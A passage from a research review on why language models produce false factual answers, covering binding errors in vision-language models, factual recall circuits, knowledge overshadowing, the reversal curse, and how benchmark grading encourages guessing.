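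These correlations are probably higher than they would be for individual scenes, because Savietto and colleagues first grouped scenes with similar overlap and averaged the models' accuracy within each group. More objects also make a close match to the target more likely, so the analysis does not fully separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the number of objects. The vectors do affect what the models report. When the experimenters replaced one colour's vector with another's, the models named the new colour in at least 85% of tests on photographs. But this doesn't show that overlap between vectors causes the errors in crowded scenes.

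Weaker evidence comes from *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025), which studied CLIP, a network that many vision-language models use to process images. The study found that single artificial neurons often responded to several features, such as both circles and squares. Features that shared more neurons tended to be easier to confuse, but the correlation was weak.

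Shared codes need not cause errors if a model also has reliable tags. Assouel and colleagues found that vision-language models keep objects apart with indices based on location, and traced binding errors to failures of this system. Their account resembles feature integration theory, and the indices are similar to the order tags language models use for text.

### Handling one object at a time

If crowded scenes cause binding errors, models should do better when they can process objects separately. Campbell and colleagues tested this with a puzzle about pairs of coloured shapes, showing the pairs either together in one image or each in a separate image. GPT-4V correctly reported all the features in 85% of the puzzles when the pairs were together and in 100% when they were separate. The other models also tended to improve unless they were already perfect, though Gemini's score on the full puzzle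 rose only from 56% to 60%. Binding was therefore probably not Gemini's main difficulty with the puzzle.

A model can also learn to separate objects itself. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to write down the coordinates, shape and colour of each object before answering, and trained other versions to answer directly. Each training image for the search task contained 50 objects, including at most one target. Both kinds of model became nearly perfect on scenes with one target, but only those that wrote down the objects first still did well on scenes with more targets. Having more targets should have made it easier to find one, so the direct models had probably learned some regularity of the training images instead of a general way to search.

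Counting gave a similar result. After training on scenes with up to 10 objects, the pointing model could count 11 to 15 objects, while the direct models' accuracy fell to 0%. All versions had trouble counting objects in photographs, even for numbers they had seen in training. Campbell and colleagues had warned that extra training on crowded scenes might reduce binding errors only by replacing shared codes with less flexible ones. The direct models' failure on new scenes is consistent with that warning.

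Pointing also changes how a model processes an image. In Molmo, which its developers had already trained to point, Haputhanthri and colleagues found that attention moved from one object to the next as the model wrote each pair of coordinates. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for an object later in the sequence, the model wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. So attention was directing the search.

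Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors. They base this on higher accuracy and less attention to distractors, but they did not count wrong combinations before and after training. Pointing also gives the model many more steps to compute an answer. Still, splitting an image helps without extra training, which suggests that separating objects is an important part of the solution.

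### How well do the errors match misbinding?

The main experiments match the four signs of misbinding to different degrees:

| Sign of misbinding | Updated values | Two keys | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers name competitors' attributes more often than guessing predicts | Yes, but the competitors are old values of the same key | Probable, but not counted | False reports of absent combinations, without a correction for guessing |
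| Errors increase with the number and similarity of competitors | Yes for number; similarity not tested | Not tested | Yes, though number and similarity partly overlap |
| The model knows each part separately | Partly: the values it gave nearly always came from the right key's list | Often: a probe could recover the right value | Yes for colour, which models found in any crowd |
| The model is right when it handles one entity at a time | A simulated break helped | Restating the pair helped, but also brought it closer | Yes: separate images and pointing both helped |

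The image experiments match best, and they support interference between shared codes more clearly than a simple limit on the number of objects. They also fit feature integration theory, since it and the interference explanation both predict that a model will do better when it handles objects separately.

The text experiments show a strong effect of load, but mostly on a model's ability to tell a current value from an outdated one, which matters when it reads a medical record or an amended contract. The error in the Battle summary was different, because the attribute came from another person. Images may produce clearer conjunction errors partly because Campbell and colleagues' scenes reuse the same few colours and shapes, whereas the text prompts usually give each entity a unique name and its own values. The language models that Tang and colleagues studied did confuse two boxes when both contained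 a pill.

A text version of the scene description task could settle much of this. The prompt would assign many people a city and a job from short lists, so that several people share each city and each job, and the model would have to report both for everyone. Researchers could vary the number of people, using filler to keep the prompt the same length, and separately vary how similar the names are. They would then count how often a wrong city belonged to someone with a similar name, to a neighbour in the list or to nobody in the prompt.

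## How are facts learned in training tied to their subjects, and how does the tie fail?

When a model must recall Obama's birthplace from its weights, it can't use the tags and pointers that bind in-context facts. Researchers have a fairly detailed account of this kind of recall, but most of it comes from studying correct answers.

### Recall in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They gave each about 1,200 unfinished sentences that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". Recall usually took three steps:

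1. Early layers enrich the subject. Their MLPs add information about Beats Music to the running vector at the last token of its name.
2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is owned by", to the end of the prompt, where the model will predict the next word.
3. In later layers, attention at the end of the prompt reads from the enriched subject vector and extracts "Apple".

To test the first step, Geva and colleagues converted the subject's vector into a ranking of words and examined the top 50. In the upper layers, nearly half of these words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the updates from ten early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling those from attention reduced it by less than 30%.

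They established the order of the other two steps by blocking attention from the end of the prompt to particular words. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

Extraction involves selecting a fact as well as copying it. In 68% of GPT-2's answers, at least one attention update ranked the answer first among all words, although the same word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. The MLPs also ranked the answer first in 31% of cases, so extraction happens mainly, but not only, through attention.

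An enriched vector can include facts about a different subject. When GPT-2's vector for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, was converted into words, "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" ranked highly, but so did "Thailand" and "Bangkok". This is one example, and the conversion is approximate, but it suggests how a swap between entities could begin before the model selects anything.

Each of the three steps could fail differently. If enrichment adds facts about a similar politician, the model may give Biden's birthplace as Obama's. If the wrong relation reaches the end of the prompt, the model may name another city linked to Obama, such as Chicago. These errors are hypothetical, since Geva and colleagues did not study wrong answers.

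### What later work has changed

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, confirmed the order of the steps in four newer models and measured the delay between them. In one experiment, Agarwal gave a model a prompt about the capital of France and replaced the vector at the end of the prompt with one from a prompt about the language of Japan. Replacing it in the middle layers tended to produce "French", while replacing it in the late layers tended to produce "Japanese". The vector therefore carried the relation first and the specific answer 10 to 16 layers later.

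Information about the country was available from the start, but at the country's own position in the prompt. Replacing the vector there in early layers changed the answer at least 90% of the time. The delay therefore came from moving the information out of that position, not from looking it up late.

A model that answers "French" when asked for France's capital has the right entity but has misbound the relation. Agarwal caused this error by patching, much as Feng and Steinhardt caused swaps between entities by exchanging tags.

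Other studies have found more routes to the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes several mechanisms that each push the model towards an answer. None is sufficient alone, and the model adds their contributions together. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined facts that change from year to year and found two routes: attention reads from the subject, and late MLPs directly boost the answer that suits the year. When a model adds up contributions, it can give a false answer even if some of them support the right one.

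### How stored facts interfere

The earlier memory example, in which the cue "Ann" retrieved Paris and some of Rome, is a linear associative memory. Such a memory represents each subject by a vector called a key and each attribute by a vector called a value. For two facts, the memory is

M = w₁ v₁k₁ᵀ + w₂ v₂k₂ᵀ

where w is the strength with which it stores each fact. Multiplying M by the first key retrieves

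w₁ (k₁ · k₁) v₁ + w₂ (k₂ · k₁) v₂

Suppose the keys have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, meaning that the two subjects have similar codes, and that the values are orthogonal, meaning that they do not overlap at all. The memory then returns these amounts of each value:

| Strength of the second fact | Asked about the first subject | Asked about the second subject |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 1.0 of its own value, 0.8 of the other | 1.0 of its own value, 0.8 of the other |
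| 1.5 times the first | 1.0 of its own value, 1.2 of the other | 1.5 of its own value, 0.8 of the other |

When the two facts are equally strong, the memory answers both questions correctly. When the second is 1.5 times as strong, the memory returns the second fact's value for both questions, so the first subject gets the second one's attribute but not the reverse. With a cosine of 0.8, this error occurs once the second fact is more than 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as strong as the first. With a cosine of 0.3, the second fact would have to be more than 3.3 times as strong.

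This toy model leaves out most of what a language model does. It has no separate relation, so each subject has only one fact. It also has a single linear layer, whereas a real MLP can filter out weak matches entirely.

The toy's most important omission is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce errors, whereas the toy only adds the facts together. Two keys with a cosine of 0.8 are different enough that even a linear memory could store both facts perfectly. Interference should matter more when a model has seen the rarer fact too few times to correct the error, or when it must store more facts than its vectors can keep apart.

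Models may store facts in the subject's vector rather than in the MLP. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on invented facts. Each subject's vector was roughly a sum of vectors for its attributes, one for each relation, and the MLP selected the attribute the question asked for. When the researchers gave the MLP suitable vectors for an entirely new set of facts, it answered correctly without more training, which it could not have done if it stored the facts itself.

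In that arrangement, all the facts about one person share a vector, so a model might be more likely to confuse two facts about Obama than to attribute a fact about Biden to him. The main experiments used small models, with only preliminary tests on full-size ones, so they show one way interference can arise but don't establish that large models fail this way.

### Common facts displace rarer ones

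The toy's one-way errors resemble knowledge overshadowing, in which a model ignores part of a question and gives the answer that usually goes with the rest. Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced the term in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). For example, when asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model OLMo included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men.

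The cause of that error is unclear. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones, so the model may have lacked the knowledge to answer. To rule this out, they trained models on invented facts that included the rarer answers. They paired groups of similarly worded facts and varied how many more examples the common group had than the rare one.

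They then measured how often a model gave the common answer to a question about the rarer fact. They divided this by how often it gave the common answer when that was correct. If the figures were 60% and 80%, the relative error rate would be 75%. Two of the models, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and Pythia with 410 million, had these rates:

| Common to rare examples | Llama 2, event locations | Llama 2, event times | Pythia, event locations | Pythia, event times |
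|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 51% | 46% | 30% | 17% |
| 25 to 1 | 59% | 50% | 34% | 19% |
| 50 to 1 | 68% | 59% | 43% | 22% |
| 100 to 1 | 74% | 71% | 60% | 26% |

The right answers were in both models' training data, so missing knowledge cannot explain these errors. The models could still have learned the rarer facts poorly.

#### The log-linear law

In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. They varied three quantities separately and found that the error rate rose with the logarithm of each. For popularity, the law is

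R = α log(P / P_c)

where R is the relative error rate, P is the ratio of common to rare examples, and α and P_c are constants. Every doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to the error rate.

The second quantity was relative length, the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare fact from the common one. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word is "singer", one of seven words, so the relative length is 7. One model answered "Kim Jong Un", as if "singer" were missing. The third quantity was model size, and larger models made more of these errors.

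Zhang and colleagues then used the law to predict error rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The predictions were off by an average of 8% of the true rate, so if the true rate was 50%, the prediction would typically be off by about 4 percentage points.

The 2024 results fit the law less consistently. For Llama 2 on event locations, each doubling of the ratio added about 6 to 8 percentage points to the error rate, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On event times, the increase per doubling grew from about 4 points to 12. The law must also stop holding at some point, because error rates level off near 100%. Llama 2 reached 100% on random sequences at a ratio of 100 to 1.

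Larger models tended to show more overshadowing in these experiments, but not in every case. In the 2024 tests on random sequences at a ratio of 100 to 1, the smallest Pythia model had an error rate of 96% and the largest 93%.

#### What the toy explains

The toy memory accounts for the effects of popularity and length. More examples of a fact should increase its strength, and more shared words should make the two keys more alike. If each word contributes equally to the key and different words do not overlap, the cosine is

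cosine = 1 − 1/L

where L is the relative length. For the North Korea prompt, the cosine is 6/7, or 0.86, so a common fact wins once it is about 1.17 times as strong as the rare one. For a two-word prompt with one shared word, it must be twice as strong.

But the toy model does not produce the log-linear rise, because for a single pair of facts it switches abruptly from the right answer to the wrong one. Across many pairs with different overlaps, the switches would happen at different points, so errors would rise gradually, but not necessarily log-linearly. Zhang and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which models generalise too far from the common pattern. They derived a mathematical bound suggesting that popularity and length both improve generalisation on the common fact, and argue that this makes models worse at the rare fact.

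### Phrases that trigger a false answer

The overshadowing account focuses on the condition that a model ignores, while Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, focus on the words that lead it towards the false answer. They call these words a subsequence because they need not be adjacent in the prompt.

In their example, a text describes a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but OLMo tends to write "Elton John", who was born in England. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" even more likely. The added sentence gives no reason to think that the singer is Elton John, but its words are associated with him because he wrote songs for the film.

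Sun and colleagues measure the association between an output o and a subsequence s as

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o given s) / P(o)]

If a name appears in 2% of all outputs but in 16% when the prompt contains certain words, the association between those words and the name is ln 8, or about 2.1. If the subsequences are independent, the log-probability of an output is its baseline plus the sum of these associations. When the baselines are similar, the model makes an error if the associations with the false answer add up to more than those with the true one. The sum is a simplification, because phrases in real sentences often depend on one another.

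To find what triggered a particular error, the researchers searched for the words in the prompt most likely to reproduce it when the rest of the prompt changed. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the words they found, up to half the prompt's length, reproduced the false output 46.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for words chosen by the best rival method. GPT-4o, for example, mistook a link to one paper for a link to a famous 2014 paper about the Adam training method. Fragments of the link still produced "Adam" when random text surrounded them.

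The associations seem to come from the training data. For OLMo, whose training text is public, the researchers measured what share of the documents containing the trigger also contained the false output. This share correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error. The correlation suggests that many false answers reflect words that occur together in the training text, though it does not prove that these documents caused the errors. Tong and colleagues' example of Eric Clapton and the record label, described earlier, fits this pattern.

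### Misbinding or a biased choice?

Many overshadowing errors are misbindings by the definition used here. For example, when asked who wrote a paper comparing scaling laws across model designs, DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. The model may have stored both author-paper pairings and produced the more common one, so the error doesn't show that the correct pairing was lost.

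In the toy memory, when the second fact is 1.5 times as strong as the first, asking about the first subject returns 1.0 of its own value and 1.2 of the other. Dividing each amount by the strength of its fact gives 1.0 and 0.8, so the right answer is again the larger. The memory still held the information needed to tell the subjects apart, and only the choice between the answers was biased. The binding is lost only if the two keys are identical, because both questions then return the same mixture and no correction can make both answers right.

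Zhang and colleagues' method for reducing overshadowing works like this correction. It takes the model's predictions for the full prompt and subtracts the predictions it makes when the overshadowed word is hidden. In the toy example, hiding the part of the key unique to the first subject leaves scores of 0.8 for that subject's value and 1.2 for the other. Subtracting these from the full-key scores of 1.0 and 1.2 leaves 0.2 and 0, so the right value now scores higher.

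On a test built from random sequences, this method raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy from 21% to 47% and a Mistral model's from 22% to 50%. So for at least a quarter of the questions, the models had enough information to answer correctly but gave the common answer instead. About half the answers were still wrong after the correction, and some of these may involve facts that the models had never learned well or could not tell apart.

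The error rate rose with relative length even when popularity stayed the same. A simple preference for common answers therefore cannot be the whole explanation either, because it would not depend on how similar two questions are. Similarity and frequency seem to work together, as they do in the toy example, which supports the interference explanation.

These errors more closely resemble cases in which a familiar colour-shape pairing replaces the one on display. They are not illusory conjunctions in the strict sense, because the stored pairings can remain intact. Testing for errors in both directions would help separate bias from lost binding. If a model gives the common answer to the rare question but never the reverse, it can still tell the two facts apart to some extent but is biased towards the more frequent one. If it makes both errors equally often when the facts are equally common,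 it probably can't distinguish the subjects.

### How far is a question from anything the model has learned?

Overshadowing requires a competing fact, but a model can also answer when it has no relevant fact. Researchers can study the difference by measuring how close the model's internal state comes to a stored memory.

This approach borrows the idea of a basin from older models of memory. In *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026), a memory's basin is the set of starting states from which the network settles on that memory. In one demonstration, a network of 400 units recovered a stored pattern from a copy with 28% of its units flipped. Transformers do not follow the same equations, but *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) argues that a network can form basins without those equations.

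Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, looked for basins in the small model Qwen2.5-3B. They trained it to recall random five-digit codes for 1,600 invented identifiers, such as E000836. For each identifier, they averaged the model's final-layer vectors over several wordings of the question and treated the result as the centre of a basin. They then measured how far other questions were from the nearest centre, just before the model wrote the first digit:

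| Question | Average distance to the nearest centre |
|---|---|
| Learned identifier, familiar wording | 22 |
| Learned identifier, new wording | 35 |
| Learned identifier, with a different code in the prompt | 102 |
| Identifier absent from training | 133 |

When the added weights that held the codes were switched on, the model gave a code even for identifiers it had never seen. Liang and colleagues conclude that such hallucinations happen because there is no basin to reach. By contrast, when the prompt contained a conflicting code, the nearest centre was the identifier's own in 96% of cases, but Liang and colleagues scored only 32% of the answers as correct. The model could therefore be closest to the right memory and still answer wrongly.

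#### Whose code was it?

Roughly a third of the codes that the model invented for unseen identifiers belonged to other identifiers. That is 17 to 21 times the rate expected by chance, which is just under 2%. On the surface, each of these matches looks like a misbinding.

But only about 16% of the matching codes belonged to the identifier whose basin was nearest. Liang and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to a bias in the output layer towards codes it had often produced in training. Answers that come from this bias are guesses, as when one version of the model gave the code 95991 to two different unseen identifiers.

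A minority of errors may have been real swaps. In 9 of 100 questions about unseen identifiers, the model seemed to start moving towards the basin of a similar identifier, such as E001050 when the question was about E002050. The average distance in these cases was still about 120, well above the 22 typical of a learned identifier. The researchers also tracked 60 questions on a map of the model's vectors while it wrote all five digits, and 31 ended up in another identifier's basin. The two figures come from different measures, and neither reliably estimates how common such swaps are.

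The share of codes that belonged to somebody else also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. In a further test with a single question wording, the share rose from 31% to 81% when they gave the model more added weights for storing the codes. Because the share varies this much with the set-up, it is weak evidence of how often ordinary errors match another entity.

Liang and colleagues also tested 196 real facts about capitals, languages and continents the model had learned in its original training. The average distance was 45 for correct answers and 88 for wrong ones. But they built the basin centres only from facts the model answered correctly, so each correct answer had its own centre nearby and the wrong ones had none, which alone would produce some of the gap. When they built centres only from facts about capitals, distance no longer separated right from wrong answers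 about languages or continents.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) disputes the view that false answers lack a basin, describing them as having stable basins of their own. Disturbing a single step turned a correct answer into a false one 87.5% of the time. The two views may apply to different errors. A model has no stored fact to find for an identifier it has never seen, whereas a model that answers the same question correctly on some runs and wrongly on others has two competing answers available.

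### Is the reversal curse a binding problem?

A model trained on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't say who Mary Stone's husband is. This weakness is called the reversal curse, and *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* gives two reasons why it could be a failure of binding.

The first way the tie can fail is through inconsistency between two representations of the same subject. When Mary is the subject of a question, the model represents her in its early layers, after reading her name. When she is the answer, it represents her in its late layers, before writing her name. If training doesn't link these representations, the model can't use what it learned about Mary as an answer when she is the subject.

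The second is entanglement, which means that learning about one person also changes the representation of another. Suppose that two names activate the same MLP with patterns α and β, producing the representations a and b. One step of training changes a by

Δa = −η |α|² g_a − η (α · β) g_b

where η is the size of the step, and g_a and g_b are the gradients, which show how a and b affect the error. Without overlap, the second term is zero. If both patterns have length 1 and their overlap is 0.8, whatever the model learns about the second person also shifts the first, by 80% as much. This is the same kind of overlap as in the toy memory, but here it causes interference while the model is learning instead of when it answers.

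#### The tests

The researchers first replaced names with a separate vector for each entity. They trained ordinary transformers on invented facts involving six pairs of opposite relations, such as husband and wife. The training data included both directions of every fact for some entities but only one direction for others. They then tested the models on the missing direction.

The models learned to reverse facts well. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Transformers can therefore learn reversal in principle.

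The researchers then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Standard transformers got 0% of the reversed questions right, whatever their depth. A modified model that predicted internal representations instead of names did much better, which supports the inconsistency argument.

Entanglement also seemed to matter. The modified model did worse when more entities shared each name token, and deeper versions dropped to almost zero with 20 entities per token. Adding a memory layer that gave each name its own representation greatly improved the results. Widening the ordinary layers to add a similar number of weights helped only a little, so lack of capacity was not the main problem. But the memory layer did not help standard transformers, which still had the inconsistency.

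#### What the results leave open

The modified model depended on the researchers knowing where it would represent each entity. The memory layer relied on every name belonging to exactly one entity, which is rarely true outside an experiment. For example, it would have treated "Bob Dylan" and "Robert Zimmerman" as two people. The researchers acknowledge they have not found a general solution.

Sun and colleagues give a simpler explanation of the reversal curse, which is that associations run in one direction. The toy memory has the same property. Tom's key retrieves Mary's vector, but using her vector as a cue retrieves nothing if it doesn't overlap with any key. The binding account adds an explanation of why models don't learn the general rule that if A is B's wife, then B is A's husband, even after many examples of both directions.

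Even if that account is right, the reversal curse is a different failure from an illusory conjunction. A model that cannot name Mary's husband has failed to connect two representations of one person, not mixed up two people. The results on shared names are closer to illusory conjunctions, since they suggest that learning about one person can disturb what a model stores about another with a similar name. But they measure how well models reverse facts, not how often a model names Mary Smith's husband when asked about Mary Stone's.

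## Which factual errors come from missing knowledge or a readiness to guess?

A model can mistakenly attribute Martha's birthplace to Marta only if it has learned where Martha was born. Many questions are about facts that a model never learned, or that its training text never contained. The main alternative to the misbinding explanation is that most false answers occur because the model lacks the fact and its training has rewarded it for answering anyway.

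For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. A model that had confused Kalai with one particular person should have given that person's birthday each time, so the three different dates look more like guesses.

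### Why imitating text produces false statements

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers refine the base model, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces false statements even if the text contains no mistakes, and that post-training fails to remove them because of how developers grade models.

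The argument about pretraining starts with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. Half the statements are true and the rest are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can be used to do this by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of a base model's generated statements that are false is at least twice its sorting error rate, minus some small corrections. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate false ones.

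Sorting correct text from incorrect text is easy when the text follows a pattern, as spelling does. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the birthday of someone it has not read about from other people's birthdays, however many it has read.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such people there are using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a model reads 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. The chance that the next statement will be about someone new is then roughly 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The number of facts seen once indicates how much the model has not seen, but those facts are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

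Kalai and Vempala (2023) first connected this estimate to hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. *Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions that follow from their work: a base model that fits its training text well must produce some falsehoods if the unseen share is large enough, and its rate of falsehoods will roughly equal that share.

#### The bound

The 2025 version also covers questions and the answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

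error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by N, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. For a language model, δ is the gap between how often its own statements exceed a certain probability and how often the training statements do. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better by raising or lowering all those probabilities together.

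Suppose that a model learns from 100 million statements of birthdays, that 20% of them are the only statement about that person, and that δ is zero. Each question has 364 wrong answers. The bound is then

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000 ≈ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18

At least 18% of the model's answers will be false. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated model could keep its errors to about 20% in this case, so the lower bound is close to the best possible. The bound is much weaker for small training sets, falling to about 8% with one million statements.

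The bound assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others. Most facts are more predictable than birthdays. For example, someone with a Norwegian name is more likely to come from Oslo than from Lima, so a model can guess birthplaces better than the bound implies. The error rate also weights each question by how often it appears in the training text, where Einstein's birthday appears far more often than the birthday of someone known only from an obituary.

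More importantly, the floor applies only to base models. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would imitate ordinary text very badly, so its δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues stress that a finished product could avoid hallucinations by answering what it knows and declining everything else. The floor therefore can't explain why so many products still hallucinate.

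### Why models answer when they don't know

Kalai and colleagues blame models' readiness to guess on the tests that developers compete on. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average if it guesses and none if it says "I don't know". Guessing never scores worse, however unsure the model is, so developers who tune their models to do well on these tests will tend to produce models that guess.

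Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to say so in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance of being right, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and the model that is 30% sure would lose 0.4 points on average by guessing. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

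Giving a model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an admission of ignorance whenever the search fails. Missing facts and grading also don't account for every error. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in ten out of ten attempts, although the word was in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a model poorly suited to the task, since it reads tokens instead of letters. They also note that models repeat false claims from their training text. If a web page blames one man for another's crime and a model repeats the claim, the model has accurately reproduced a person's mistake without guessing or misbinding anything.

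### How a familiar name can lead to a false answer

Grading explains why a model might learn to guess, but not what determines when it guesses. Some evidence on this comes from *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used them to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises the athlete or film in a question.

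By intervening on these directions, the researchers could make a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes for unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused. They had found the directions in the base model, so post-training seems to have linked refusal to a recognition signal that already existed.

The directions also disrupted attention heads in later layers that normally carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt, which is the extraction step that Geva and colleagues described. Intervening on recognition may therefore change what the model retrieves as well as whether it answers, which makes the invented attributes harder to interpret.

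In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a related mechanism in their model Claude. A circuit, or group of interacting features, is active by default and leads the model to say that it doesn't know. Features that signal a known entity switch this circuit off. The researchers suggested that hallucinations often happen when those features switch it off wrongly.

This could happen because a model can recognise a person without knowing a particular fact about them. Suppose a model has read a footballer's name in hundreds of match reports, none of which mentioned his school. When someone asks which school he went to, the familiar name suppresses the refusal, so the model has to produce a school even though it has none stored for him. It would be less likely to make this error about a completely unknown player, because nothing would suppress the refusal.

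A model may even answer a question that it represents as unanswerable. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question can be answered separately from whether the model will abstain.

These studies give good evidence that recognizing an entity affects whether a model refuses to answer. They are weaker evidence of how many ordinary errors arise this way, because the experimenters triggered the false answers in the interventions. A more direct test would collect errors that a model makes without intervention, suppress its known-entity features and count how often it then says that it doesn't know. That would explain only why the model answered, not whether the school it gave for the footballer was a common school name or a teammate's school.

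### How much do models differ in their readiness to guess?

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and publishes the results, launched a test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. At the launch, it made much the same complaint about grading as Kalai and colleagues had (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version of the test has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models answer each question once and without tools, so they must rely on learned facts.

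Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out every question that the model got right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. When the model did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and otherwise answered partially or not at all, so the figure is not the share of all its answers that were false.

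Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives figures for three other models, from Anthropic and Google. Multiplying each rate by the share of questions the model did not get right gives its false answers as a share of all questions:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% |
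| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% | about 50% |

The 65% for Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its net score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy fell between that of Opus and that of the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which got 79% right. Astra must therefore have answered between 12% and 21% of all the questions wrongly.

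Missing knowledge alone cannot explain this pattern. Argon failed to give the right answer to 52% of the questions and Opus to only 35%, yet Opus gave about eight times as many false answers. Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, but its scores imply a hallucination rate of about 57%. LFM3-1.7B, which is too small to store many facts, had a rate of 8%, the third lowest of all. These models differ mainly in how often they decline to answer.

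A comparison within one model supports the same conclusion. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium effort. Changing the effort does not change the weights, so the model had the same stored facts both times. Perhaps longer reasoning produced more candidate answers, and the model was more likely to answer once it had one.

Artificial Analysis' net score also illustrates the point about grading. It takes off one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. On an earlier set of questions, described in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the older GPT-6 Astra got 63% right and Argon got 50%. If only right answers counted, Astra would have led by 13 points. Its net score was only one point higher, 43 to 42, because about 19% of its answers were wrong, compared with 7% or 8% of Argon's.

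The rates depend on more than a model's willingness to guess. Each model's rate covers only the questions it did not get right, so the set differs between models, and for a knowledgeable model these questions may be unusually difficult or misleading. A model that guesses will also be right some of the time, which raises its accuracy and removes those guesses from the rate. So 48% may be an underestimate of what Argon knows. The rates also depend on which questions are in the test. When Artificial Analysis revised it, Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed.

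#### What the rates leave open

None of these figures shows where a wrong answer came from. Two models could each have a rate of 50% even if one picks likely values at random and the other gives attributes of similar people, because the grading treats both kinds of error alike.

Argon gave false answers to about 2% of the questions, so it cannot have stated misbound facts on more than that. Misbinding could still be more common, and could cause some of the extra errors of Opus and GPT-6.2 Astra, because a model may be unsure of a misbound fact. In the toy memory described earlier, a rival fact beat the right one by 1.2 to 1.0. A cautious model could detect how close the two were and decline to answer. Abstentions could therefore hide misbindings as well as gaps in knowledge.

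### What wrong value does each explanation predict?

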